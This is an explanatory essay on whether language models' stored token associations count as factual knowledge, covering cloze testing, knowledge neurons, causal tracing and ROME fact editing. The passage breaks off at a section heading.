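# Do Stored Token Associations in Language Models Amount to Factual Knowledge?

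## What a language model stores and how a fact is tested

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Chat assistants run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. These models usually complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", and people who build and study them commonly say that they know the capital of Canada. Others doubt that "know" is the right word for a network that learned which words tend to follow which. The dispute is about both what happens inside the network and what knowledge is.

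Researchers use the word "knowledge" freely when they write about language models. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write that models acquire enormous amounts of knowledge simply by learning to predict words. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared this usage with philosophers' definitions of knowledge and found the usage rather haphazard.

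### Predicting the next token

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your", and smaller probabilities to the rest of its vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The same process can produce an answer to a question, because answers tend to follow questions in the training text.

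The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 405 billion of them, and its developers trained it on over 15 trillion tokens. At each position in the training text, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and computes a loss:

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

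Suppose the text reads "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". If the model gave "Ottawa" a probability of 0.60, the loss at that position is 0.51 (with natural logarithms), compared with 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss and continues with more text.

The formula has no term for truth, so a sentence in the training text changes the weights in the same way whether it is true, false or a line from a song. Jurafsky and Martin list incomplete sentences that a model could learn from completing, including "The square root of 4 is", "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" and "The professor said that". A model that often saw "he" after the last of these might come to link professors with men only. The model learns the arithmetic, the fact about an author and the prejudice by the same procedure, so the training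 method alone cannot settle whether the first two are knowledge.

### From the prompt to "Ottawa"

Most large language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of blocks with the same design. Suppose the prompt "The capital of Canada is" splits into five tokens, one per word. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers from a table learned during training. The five vectors then pass through the blocks in order, and each block adds something to each vector.

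A block has two main parts. The first is attention, which moves information between token positions. At the position of "is", attention computes a weight for each token up to that point and adds in information from those tokens, taking more from those with larger weights. The word "is" carries no information about Canada by itself, so any information about Canada at this last position must come through attention.

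The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which, unlike attention, processes just one token at a time (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2025). It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix of weights to produce a list of hidden values, called neurons. A simple function suppresses some of these values and lets others through, and a second matrix converts the result into a vector of the original length. Each neuron therefore has a pattern that activates it and a contribution it makes when active. This arrangement resembles a memory with keys and values, which led some researchers to look for "knowledge neurons", small groups of neurons that hold particular facts.

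After the last block, the network multiplies the vector at the position of "is" by one more matrix and obtains a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(Ottawa) = exp(score of Ottawa) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The network computes its answer using the same weights it uses for every other prompt, without looking up an entry such as "Canada: Ottawa". "Stored association" is a neutral name for whatever in those weights makes one token likely after others. The association behind "Ottawa" might be stored in a few neurons or spread over many blocks. It might be specific to capitals, or it might reflect only that "Canada" and "Ottawa" often appear in the same texts.

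### How strong an association is

The simplest measure of strength is the probability of the target token, which researchers usually give as a logarithm. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. A low probability can mislead on its own, because after "The capital of Canada is" a model might reasonably continue with "a", "located" or "home", and each of these takes probability away from "Ottawa" without being a rival answer. A high probability can also mislead. Fierro and colleagues point out that most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence, so they count a model as confident in a statement only if its probability is high relative to the same statement with other values filled in.

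The margin for that comparison is the log-probability of "Ottawa" minus the log-probability of a competitor such as "Toronto", a larger and more famous city. Both probabilities have the same denominator in the softmax formula, so it cancels out and the margin equals the difference between the two scores. All the numbers in the table below are invented to show how the measures behave.

| Prompt (invented figures) | p(Ottawa) | p(Toronto) | log p(Ottawa) | log p(Toronto) | Margin |
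|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada is | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.51 | −1.90 | 1.39 |
| Canada has its seat of government in | 0.06 | 0.015 | −2.81 | −4.20 | 1.39 |
| Canada's largest city is Toronto. The capital of Canada is | 0.30 | 0.60 | −1.20 | −0.51 | −0.69 |

"Ottawa" is a tenth as likely in the second row as in the first, but it is still four times as likely as "Toronto", so the margin is unchanged. The third row is more troubling because adding one true, harmless sentence before the prompt reversed the order of the two cities. Someone who ran only the first prompt would have reported a strong association and missed this reversal.

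### The cloze test

To test thousands of facts, researchers need them in a uniform format. Databases such as Wikidata store facts as triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). Researchers can turn a triple into a cloze prompt, a sentence with a missing word for the language model to fill in. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of such work, traces the cloze procedure back to Taylor in 1953.

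In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA ("LAnguage Model Analysis"), the test that most later work adopted. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it correctly predicts the missing object in a cloze sentence that expresses the fact. For each relation in their main sets of facts, they wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", filled in the subject and left the object blank. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank and scored a point if the correct one came first. The test included only objects that fit into a single token.

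The best model in the study was BERT-large, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. It has 340 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so its scores are now of historical interest, but how they vary across relations still matters. Over 41 relations from Wikidata, BERT-large ranked the right answer first for 32.3% of facts. That average is modest, since a baseline that always gave the most common object for each relation reached 22.0%. But for relations that pair each subject with one object, such as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%. Repeating one answer will not get many capitals right, so the model must have stored something about the individual countries and cities.

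Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT need not have "understood" the sentences it was trained on and could have linked objects to subjects through co-occurrence, meaning how often the words appear together. They also found that accuracy rose with how often the object appeared in the training text, but not with how often the subject did. If "Ottawa" is the city that most often appears near "Canada" in sentences about government, a model could correctly complete a sentence about Canada's capital with very little grasp of what a capital is.

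### What the rule leaves out

The definition was practical and made models easy to compare. Using it also meant assuming answers to several questions that the test did not examine.

One of them is wording. Petroni and colleagues knew that another template could give better or worse results, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what models know, since a model that fails on one phrasing might succeed on another. This is a fair defence against underestimating a model, but it leaves only failures open to revision. Fierro and colleagues note that under this protocol a single successful phrasing is enough for knowledge. In their example, a model counts as knowing the capital of Germany because it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", even though it fills in "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

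The cloze test also checks each answer only once, with no other text before the prompt. The 2021 review reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when experimenters added irrelevant statements or negations. *Illusions of Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that interfering context reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. It is debatable whether such a drop shows that a model lacks knowledge or only that it is easily distracted, since people also give wrong answers under pressure. The cloze score cannot help decide between these explanations because the test does not repeat the question with added context.

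Ranking also hides how far the top answer is ahead of the others. In the sample outputs that Petroni and colleagues printed, BERT-large gave "English" as the official language of Mauritius with a log-probability of −0.6, just ahead of "French" at −0.9. For the place where Adolphe Adam died, it gave "Paris" at −0.5 and the next city, "London", at −3.5. Both count as known facts, though the lead of "Paris" over "London" is ten times that of "English" over "French". For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the model listed "Rome" first and the correct "Florence" second, both at −1.8 after rounding, and this counts as a fact not known.

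The rule also doesn't require a model to use the fact it fills in. A model may fill in "Ottawa" as Canada's capital and still fail to name Ontario as the province where the capital lies. Someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital and that Ottawa is in Ontario could be expected to put the two facts together.

### Knowing that, knowing how, and containing

In everyday English, "know" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* distinguishes knowing a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as play the piano, and from being acquainted with a person. The dispute about Ottawa concerns knowledge of facts, which philosophers call knowing-that or propositional knowledge.

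The contrast between knowing how and knowing that goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Cath's *Knowing How* (2019) summarizes the traditional view drawn from Ryle as the claims that knowing how is some kind of ability and that it is not a kind of knowing-that. A language model clearly has an ability, since it continues text well, but on the traditional view this doesn't show whether it knows any facts. However, Ryle took knowing a fact to be a capacity too, so it is a weak objection to say that the model has only an ability. The objector would have to say which abilities knowing a fact requires and show that the model lacks them.

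In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares this with completing a nursery rhyme, where a model will follow "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little" but there is no fact it could know by doing so. The example shows at least that a very strong association can exist without a corresponding fact.

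Shanahan nevertheless accepts that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. A railway timetable similarly contains the information that a train leaves at 9:14. A passenger can learn this from the timetable, but nobody would say the timetable knows it. The timetable cannot resolve the conflict if a misprint elsewhere on the page gives 9:40 for the same train, and it cannot infer that the passenger will miss a connection. A language model is harder to classify because it responds to new sentences and sometimes combines what it has stored. But filling in one blank is similar to looking up one entry, and a timetable would pass that kind of test.

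### The question and four criteria

What must a stored association do, beyond making "Ottawa" the most likely word once, for the model to know that Ottawa is the capital of Canada? Four criteria recur in the answers. They overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's 2025 list for ascribing beliefs, which *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy is not a separate criterion here because the facts under test are true and the model has to get them right.

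Strength is the criterion closest to what the cloze test measures. The model should assign "Ottawa" a high probability after the prompt, clearly higher than "Toronto", "Montreal" or any other plausible city.

Stability across contexts requires the margin to persist when the wording or surrounding text changes but the question stays the same. The experimenter rewords the prompt or puts an unrelated paragraph before it, then checks whether "Ottawa" still scores higher. How much change a model should withstand is a matter of judgement, but few people would require it to withstand every distraction.

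Testing whether a model can use a fact in inference requires questions whose answers depend on that fact as a step. For example, a model that has stored the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital should be able to name the province Canada's capital is in, even if no sentence in its training text stated this directly.

Consistency means that the model's answers to different questions about the same fact agree. A model that names Ottawa as Canada's capital should not also agree that the capital is Toronto, and it should answer "Canada" when asked which country's capital is Ottawa. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, use this reversal to test altered models, with Canada and Ottawa as their example. If someone alters a model to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome.

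## The view that a stored association is a stored fact

When a model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa", the simplest explanation is that it stored the fact during training and then retrieved it. The Knowledge Neuron Thesis is a detailed version of this explanation. Niu and colleagues describe it as the view that language models recall facts from their training text through the weights of their MLP layers, which work like a key-value memory. Its supporters look for the parts of the network that a factual answer depends on, then change those parts to see whether the answer changes.

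### MLP layers as memories

The idea of keys and values goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out some constants, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the vector at one token position, K and V are the layer's two matrices, and f turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron pairs one row of K, its key, with one row of V, its value. The better x matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds to the output.

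To see what the keys match, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. They picked 160 keys at random, retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The standard was lenient, since a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 texts, but 65–80% of the texts fit at least one pattern.

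The values were related to what comes next. Geva and colleagues converted each value into probabilities for the next token, using the same matrix and softmax that the network applies to its final vector. In the upper layers, the value's top token matched the token that followed the key's strongest trigger text in up to 3.5% of cases. This rate is low, but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. For example, one value's top token was "each", and texts such as "But when bees and wasps resemble" activated its key.

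A neuron for Canada's capital would have a key that matches text about Canada's seat of government and a value that raises the score of "Ottawa". Geva and colleagues described what the layers store as patterns in text, and did not look for neurons like this. They found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was one that none of its individual values ranked first, so a prediction usually depends on many neurons together. Any network with two such matrices can be written as keys and values, so the formula does not show whether the layers store facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

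### Finding the neurons for one fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went from patterns to facts. They studied BERT-base, a smaller version of the model that Petroni and colleagues tested, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Given a cloze prompt and its correct answer, they gave every neuron an attribution score:

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

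In this formula,

- w is the value of one neuron, and w̄ is the value it takes when the model processes the prompt normally;
- α is a number that rises from 0 to 1, so that αw̄ rises from zero to the neuron's normal value;
- P(αw̄) is the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes the neuron at αw̄;
- ∂P/∂w is the rate at which that probability changes as the neuron's value changes.

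The integral adds up these rates between zero and the neuron's normal value. Dai and colleagues approximated it with 20 steps. Since only one neuron changes, the exact result is P(w̄) − P(0), the probability of the answer with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with the neuron at zero. If "Ottawa" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.52 with a certain neuron at zero, that neuron's score is 0.08.

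A neuron might score highly because it helps with grammar or responds to a particular word in the prompt, not because it has to do with the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine differently worded prompts for each fact. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that remained for at least about 70% of the prompts. They assumed that prompts expressing the same fact share the neurons for that fact, while neurons for grammar or wording vary from prompt to prompt.

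This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The average is small because Dai and colleagues adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until the average fell between two and five, so the overlap between different facts' neurons is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of Canada and Ireland, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When the researchers picked the most active neurons instead, these figures were 2.85 and 1.92.

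Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. The same operations on the most active neurons changed it by less than 2%. The effect is clear but moderate. If "Ottawa" had a probability of 0.60, the average reduction would lower it to about 0.43, probably still higher than any other city's.

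Dai and colleagues also used text from the web to check which sentences activate the neurons. Two neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) had an average activation of 5.77 for "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 for a sentence calling Dublin the most iconic destination in Ireland. Both sentences contain "Dublin" and "Ireland", so these neurons must respond to more than the two names appearing together. They may respond to the relation, or merely to the word "capital".

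Finally, the researchers tried to rewrite facts. For each knowledge neuron, they subtracted the vector for the old answer from the neuron's value and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. Separately, they erased whole relations by setting the values of 20 neurons to zero. Erasing the place-of-birth relation raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 106.6% on prompts about that relation and by 1.1% on prompts about others.

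### Tracing and rewriting a fact

A stronger case for the thesis came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first located the parts of the network that matter for a fact by a method called causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The capital of Canada is" normally, and the experimenter saves the vector at every token and layer.
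2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vector for "Canada" at the start. The model usually loses the answer, because it no longer has clear information about which country the prompt concerns.
3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the experimenter replaces one vector at one token and layer with the saved clean version. The rest of the computation continues from there.

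If restoring a single vector brings "Ottawa" back, that vector must carry information the answer depends on. Meng and colleagues measured this with two differences:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In an invented example, the clean run scores 0.60, the corrupted run 0.05 and the restored run 0.30. The total effect is then 0.55, and the indirect effect of the restored vector is 0.25.

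Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Canada" in "The capital of Canada is"), recovered 8.7 points on average. Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately at that position. The MLP layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the position where the model predicts the answer.

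Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons in the top layers. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Dai and colleagues scored only the neurons at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, so they could not have found anything at the position of "Canada".

To test their explanation, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP layer. To make a model give Rome as the capital of Canada, ROME works as follows.

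The first step is to find the key for Canada. ROME runs the model on short random texts that end in "Canada" and averages the hidden values of the chosen MLP layer at that token. The result is a vector k\*. The second step is to find a value for the new fact. ROME searches for an output vector v\* that makes "Rome" likely after "The capital of Canada is" when the MLP layer produces it at "Canada". The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Canada is a", so that Canada remains a country. The third step replaces the layer's second matrix, W, with

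W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes which keys commonly occur. The vector Λ is the difference between the desired output and the layer's current output, scaled so that W′k\* equals v\* exactly. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k\*. The edit should therefore change what the layer produces for "Canada" and hardly affect what it produces for "Ireland". The edit is called rank-one because the added matrix is the product of two vectors.

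Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a new dataset of false statements to which the model had assigned low probability. They measured how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, both for the edited prompt and for rephrased prompts. They also measured how often the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects, for which it was correct. The table shows their results for GPT-2 XL in percent.

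| Method | New answer ahead, edited prompt | New answer ahead, rephrased prompts | Old answer ahead, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing knowledge neurons (Dai and colleagues' method) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After further training, the model gave the new answer, but it also gave that answer for subjects that should have kept the old one. ROME mostly avoided this. Its edits also changed how the model responded to prompts worded quite differently from the edited one. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" by crediting him with the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

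Edits also worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a successor method, MEMIT, that can change up to 10,000 associations in a model.

### From an edit to a stored fact

These experiments support an argument that runs roughly like this:

- Certain MLP neurons or layers cause the model to give the correct answer.
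- Their contribution is specific to the fact, so changing them has little effect on other facts.
- Changing them in the right way makes the model give a different answer, even when the prompt has a different wording.
- The best explanation is that these parts of the network store the fact.

The causal evidence is good because the researchers intervened in the network rather than only observing it. The evidence for specificity is more mixed. The neurons that Dai and colleagues found for different relations hardly overlapped, but facts with the same relation shared more than one of their roughly four neurons. ROME's key identifies Canada but not the capital relation, so the edit changes the layer's output at "Canada" in any sentence. The relation affects the edit only through v\*, which the search selects for its effect on what the model predicts after a prompt about the capital.

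The argument's last step is its weakest, because a part of the network can influence an answer without storing it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares knowledge neurons to highway signs, which direct drivers to a city without containing it. It repeated Dai and colleagues' attribution method on 20 prompts and examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers included words as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Switching off the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas it would be expected to fall if those neurons stored the answer. The results are only loosely comparable with those of Dai and colleagues, whose filtering left about four neurons per fact, but they show that a high attribution score is poor evidence of storage.

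ROME is harder to explain in this way, because it writes a new answer into the weights and the model then uses that answer in new sentences. The edit shows that the layer *can* store an association between Canada and Rome, but not that it stored the original association with Ottawa, because a strong enough new signal could override one that comes from elsewhere. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. The evidence about where the original association was stored therefore comes mainly from causal tracing, and Niu and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues (2023) found discrepancies between tracing results and the effects of ROME edits.

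### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Supporters of the thesis have also revised it. If four neurons store a fact, switching them off should remove it, but when Dai and colleagues did this, the probability of the answer fell by less than a third. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model can store the same fact in several sets of neurons, each of which is enough by itself. This would explain the small drop. In their example of a fact with ten knowledge neurons, switching off neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3, 4 and 5 makes little difference, but switching off all five makes the probability of the answer collapse.

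Chen and colleagues called these degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for different structures that can perform the same function. Each set may also help to store other facts, so the sets are not simply spare copies. To keep the search manageable, the researchers looked only for pairs of neurons where removing either one had little effect but removing both had a large one.

The same group later removed this restriction in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) and searched for sets of any size. In GPT-2, switching off some of a fact's sets lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32% on average, and switching off all of them lowered it by 55.60%. The revised thesis predicts this contrast. Without such a test, the revised thesis would be hard to refute, since a supporter could attribute any failed attempt to erase a fact to an undiscovered copy.

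Duplicate storage is no reason to deny that a model has stored a fact. A library with three copies of an atlas still contains the information that Ottawa is Canada's capital. But the revised view no longer includes the claim that each fact is stored in one small, identifiable place.

### Neurons for a prompt or for a fact

A more serious problem is that different wordings of the same question may depend on different neurons. Dai and colleagues assumed that paraphrases share their knowledge neurons, and their filter discarded neurons that did not fit this assumption. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the assumption in GPT-2 and the newer LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b.

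They found the knowledge neurons for each wording separately and computed a consistency score:

score = neurons found for more than one wording ÷ neurons found for any wording

For instance, if "The capital of Canada is" yields neurons 1, 2 and 3, and "Canada's seat of government is" yields neurons 3, 4 and 5, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. The researchers used a fixed threshold to divide facts into consistent and inconsistent ones. Under all three methods of finding the neurons, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. These shares depend on the threshold, but even the facts that counted as consistent in LLaMA3-8b had average scores below 0.2, so most of their neurons appeared for just one wording.

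Attempts to erase facts had similar results. When Chen and colleagues removed the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact in LLaMA3-8b, the effect hardly carried over to other wordings (a generalization score of 0.04 out of 1). Removing the neurons for all the wordings raised the score to 0.40 but also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

Chen and colleagues concluded that, for these facts, the neurons are tied to the query (the particular prompt) and not to the fact. When they weakened a prompt's highest attention scores, its knowledge neurons became less active, while other neurons changed little. On their account, the MLP layers store the information and attention selects which neurons to use for a given prompt. They called this the Query Localization assumption and presented it as an improvement on the Knowledge Neuron Thesis, with the original version as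 a special case.

This concession is larger than they suggest. A model might answer "Ottawa" to both wordings and seem consistent while using a different association for each. If so, it has stored several links between kinds of prompts and the same answer, rather than the single fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital. A supporter could reply that people also learn a fact on several occasions and may recall it in different ways. But people can usually recognize that these are the same fact, and separate neurons give no evidence that the model connects its associations.

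### The most recent evidence

The newest defence focuses on the entities that facts are about, rather than on individual facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond reliably to one person, place or other entity across differently worded prompts. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a neuron impaired recall of facts about its entity, and activating it was often enough to make the model produce such facts. The search found candidate entity cells in seven models from five families, usually in early layers.

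This is strong evidence that some information in language models has a definite location. It supports the first step in Meng and colleagues' account, in which the model identifies the subject before recalling its properties. But an entity cell for Canada would not be a stored fact about Canada. It would give access to the capital, the population and the flag alike, and the link to "Ottawa" would still have to be elsewhere.

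Another line of work builds MLP layers that store facts by design. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) uses a mathematical construction to set the weights of such layers and makes them usable within transformers. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) continues this work and describes the earlier studies as strong evidence that language models store facts in MLPs. Both papers report a consistent finding that the number of facts trained models can store grows with their size about as fast as theory allows. These results show that MLP layers are well suited to storing facts. They are less informative about what a fact is, because this research counts any key paired with a value as a fact, even an arbitrary pairing of tokens.

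Researchers still disagree about how reliably they can find the responsible neurons. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) studied how five models recall records about internet networks. One method ranked neurons by how well their activity predicted the information, and another intervened on neurons to measure their effect. The two methods agreed on the responsible neuron in one of the five models. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) regards ROME and MEMIT as strong evidence that local changes can edit some forms of knowledge, but notes that most editing research deals with facts stated as triples because these are easiest to test.

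Locating information in a model has nevertheless become routine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how models work internally, describes it as a standard first step before intervening on a model. The survey makes the fairly modest claim that methods for locating information can identify where it is easiest to read out or has the most causal influence.

### From stored to known

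Even if the MLP layers do store that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, it takes a further premise to conclude that the model *knows* this, since an encyclopedia stores the fact as well. Supporters of the thesis rarely argue for that premise. Dai and colleagues adopted Petroni and colleagues' cloze rule, which makes the step from stored to known automatic, and the neurons only explain how the model meets the rule. Beyond that, they called it an open question whether a transformer can use what it has stored in a generalized way, such as for reasoning.

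Meng and colleagues mostly wrote of "factual associations", a term that leaves open whether the model has knowledge, although they also referred in passing to "other kinds of learned beliefs" that they had not studied. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* went further and claimed that degenerate neurons give models a robust mastery of facts. The evidence was that the answer survives when some of the neurons fail. That kind of stability does not by itself show mastery, since keeping a backup copy of an encyclopedia provides it too.

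*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the most developed argument that a stored association is a stored fact. It argues that learning facts means learning how things and properties relate in the world, and that MLP layers can encode such relations. In its simplified example, one neuron represents the Golden Gate Bridge and another represents being in San Francisco. A strong weight from the first to the second encodes the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and the model recalls this fact when the first neuron becomes active. The paper adds that real models rarely assign one neuron to one concept, so the same connection would usually involve many neurons.

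This answers part of the encyclopedia objection, because these weights help produce the model's answer, while ink on a page does nothing until somebody reads it. But the example depends on the second neuron representing *being in* San Francisco. If the neuron only made the words "San Francisco" more likely, the same strong weight would encode a tendency to continue text in a certain way, and the model would still give the same answer to the same prompt.

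ROME gives some reason to suspect that the associations are closer to such habits. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that its edits work in only one direction. They say the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Niu and colleagues cite failures of this kind, and failures on synonyms, as part of their case that MLP layers do not store knowledge at all.

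## The view that only patterns of words are stored

Niu and colleagues accept that some neurons influence factual answers and that editing an MLP layer can change those answers. In their view, however, the layers store "token expression patterns", regularities in which tokens appear in which surroundings, rather than knowledge. People can often describe such a pattern in terms of grammar or meaning, but it does not correspond exactly to a grammatical rule or a fact. If this is right, the weights behind "Ottawa" make that word likely after certain phrases about Canada without encoding that Ottawa is the capital of Canada.

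To support this view, they used Dai and colleagues' method to search for neurons that handle grammar, and checked whether ROME's edits carry over to synonyms and reversed statements.

### Neurons for "this" and "those"

Edits to facts are hard to test thoroughly, because almost any city could replace Ottawa and each replacement would have different consequences. Grammar allows stricter tests with minimal pairs. These are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that only one is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". Niu and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs. In each pair, a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") has to match its noun in number.

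The 1,000 pairs contain 283 different combinations of a determiner and a noun, such as "those horses". The researchers put each combination into all 1,000 sentences and searched BERT for neurons with high attribution scores for the determiner across these sentences. The search found one neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% with "that" (an appendix gives 88% and 81%), but for none with "these" or "those". It found another for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". BERT therefore seemed to have a "singular neuron" and a "plural neuron", which the researchers had found with the same method as the neurons for a fact.

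The full results are less clear-cut. The researchers excluded another neuron that appeared in about 90% of combinations with "this" or "that", because it also had a strong role in 3% of those with "these". When the missing word was the noun instead of the determiner, they listed more than 20 neurons for the singular and more than 20 for the plural.

They then switched off the plural neuron. All the plural words they tested became less likely, including "two", "several" and "various", which they had not used in the search. Most singular words became more likely. Switching off the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

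However, switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" much less likely. English grammar allows a singular noun after "scattered", as in "scattered rioting", but people use the word more often with plural nouns. The likelihood of other words that can go with either number, such as "any", also changed, but by less. Niu and colleagues concluded that the two neurons reflect which words tend to occur together and do not represent grammatical number.

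The example supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. "Scattered" usually describes more than one thing, so a neuron that represented the idea of "more than one" would also affect that word. To rule this out, the researchers would need a word that often accompanies plural nouns for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

### Shifted probabilities, unchanged answers

According to figures on Niu and colleagues' poster, the edits made "that" about three times as likely on average and reduced "those" to about 40% of its earlier probability. If both changes apply to the same prompt, the margin between the two words shrinks by about 2.1 on the logarithmic scale, which is not enough to reverse a strong preference. If "those" was 50 times as likely as "that" before the edit, it would still be about six times as likely afterwards.

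This is roughly what happened. After the edit, BERT's accuracy in selecting the correct determiner fell from 100% to 94.8% on the original pairs, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related sets of sentences.

The same method also does poorly on facts. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They infer that information is concentrated in these neurons, but that the rest of the model determines the final output.

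They also compared how concentrated grammatical and factual information are, using a score that is 1 if every prompt in a group has the same pattern of attribution across neurons and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. In BERT, groups of prompts about determiners scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and groups about facts scored between 0.21 and 0.87. Most of the neurons for both were in the top layers. The researchers took this as a sign that one mechanism may handle both.

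Causal tracing gave similar results. Meng and colleagues had found that MLP layers matter most at the subject and attention matters most at the end of the prompt. When Niu and colleagues traced grammatical choices in GPT-2 XL, this division was no longer clear. For subject-verb agreement, MLP layers had their strongest effect higher in the network than attention did. Many individual facts did not show the division either, although it appeared in the average over many facts.

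### When Canada's capital becomes Rome

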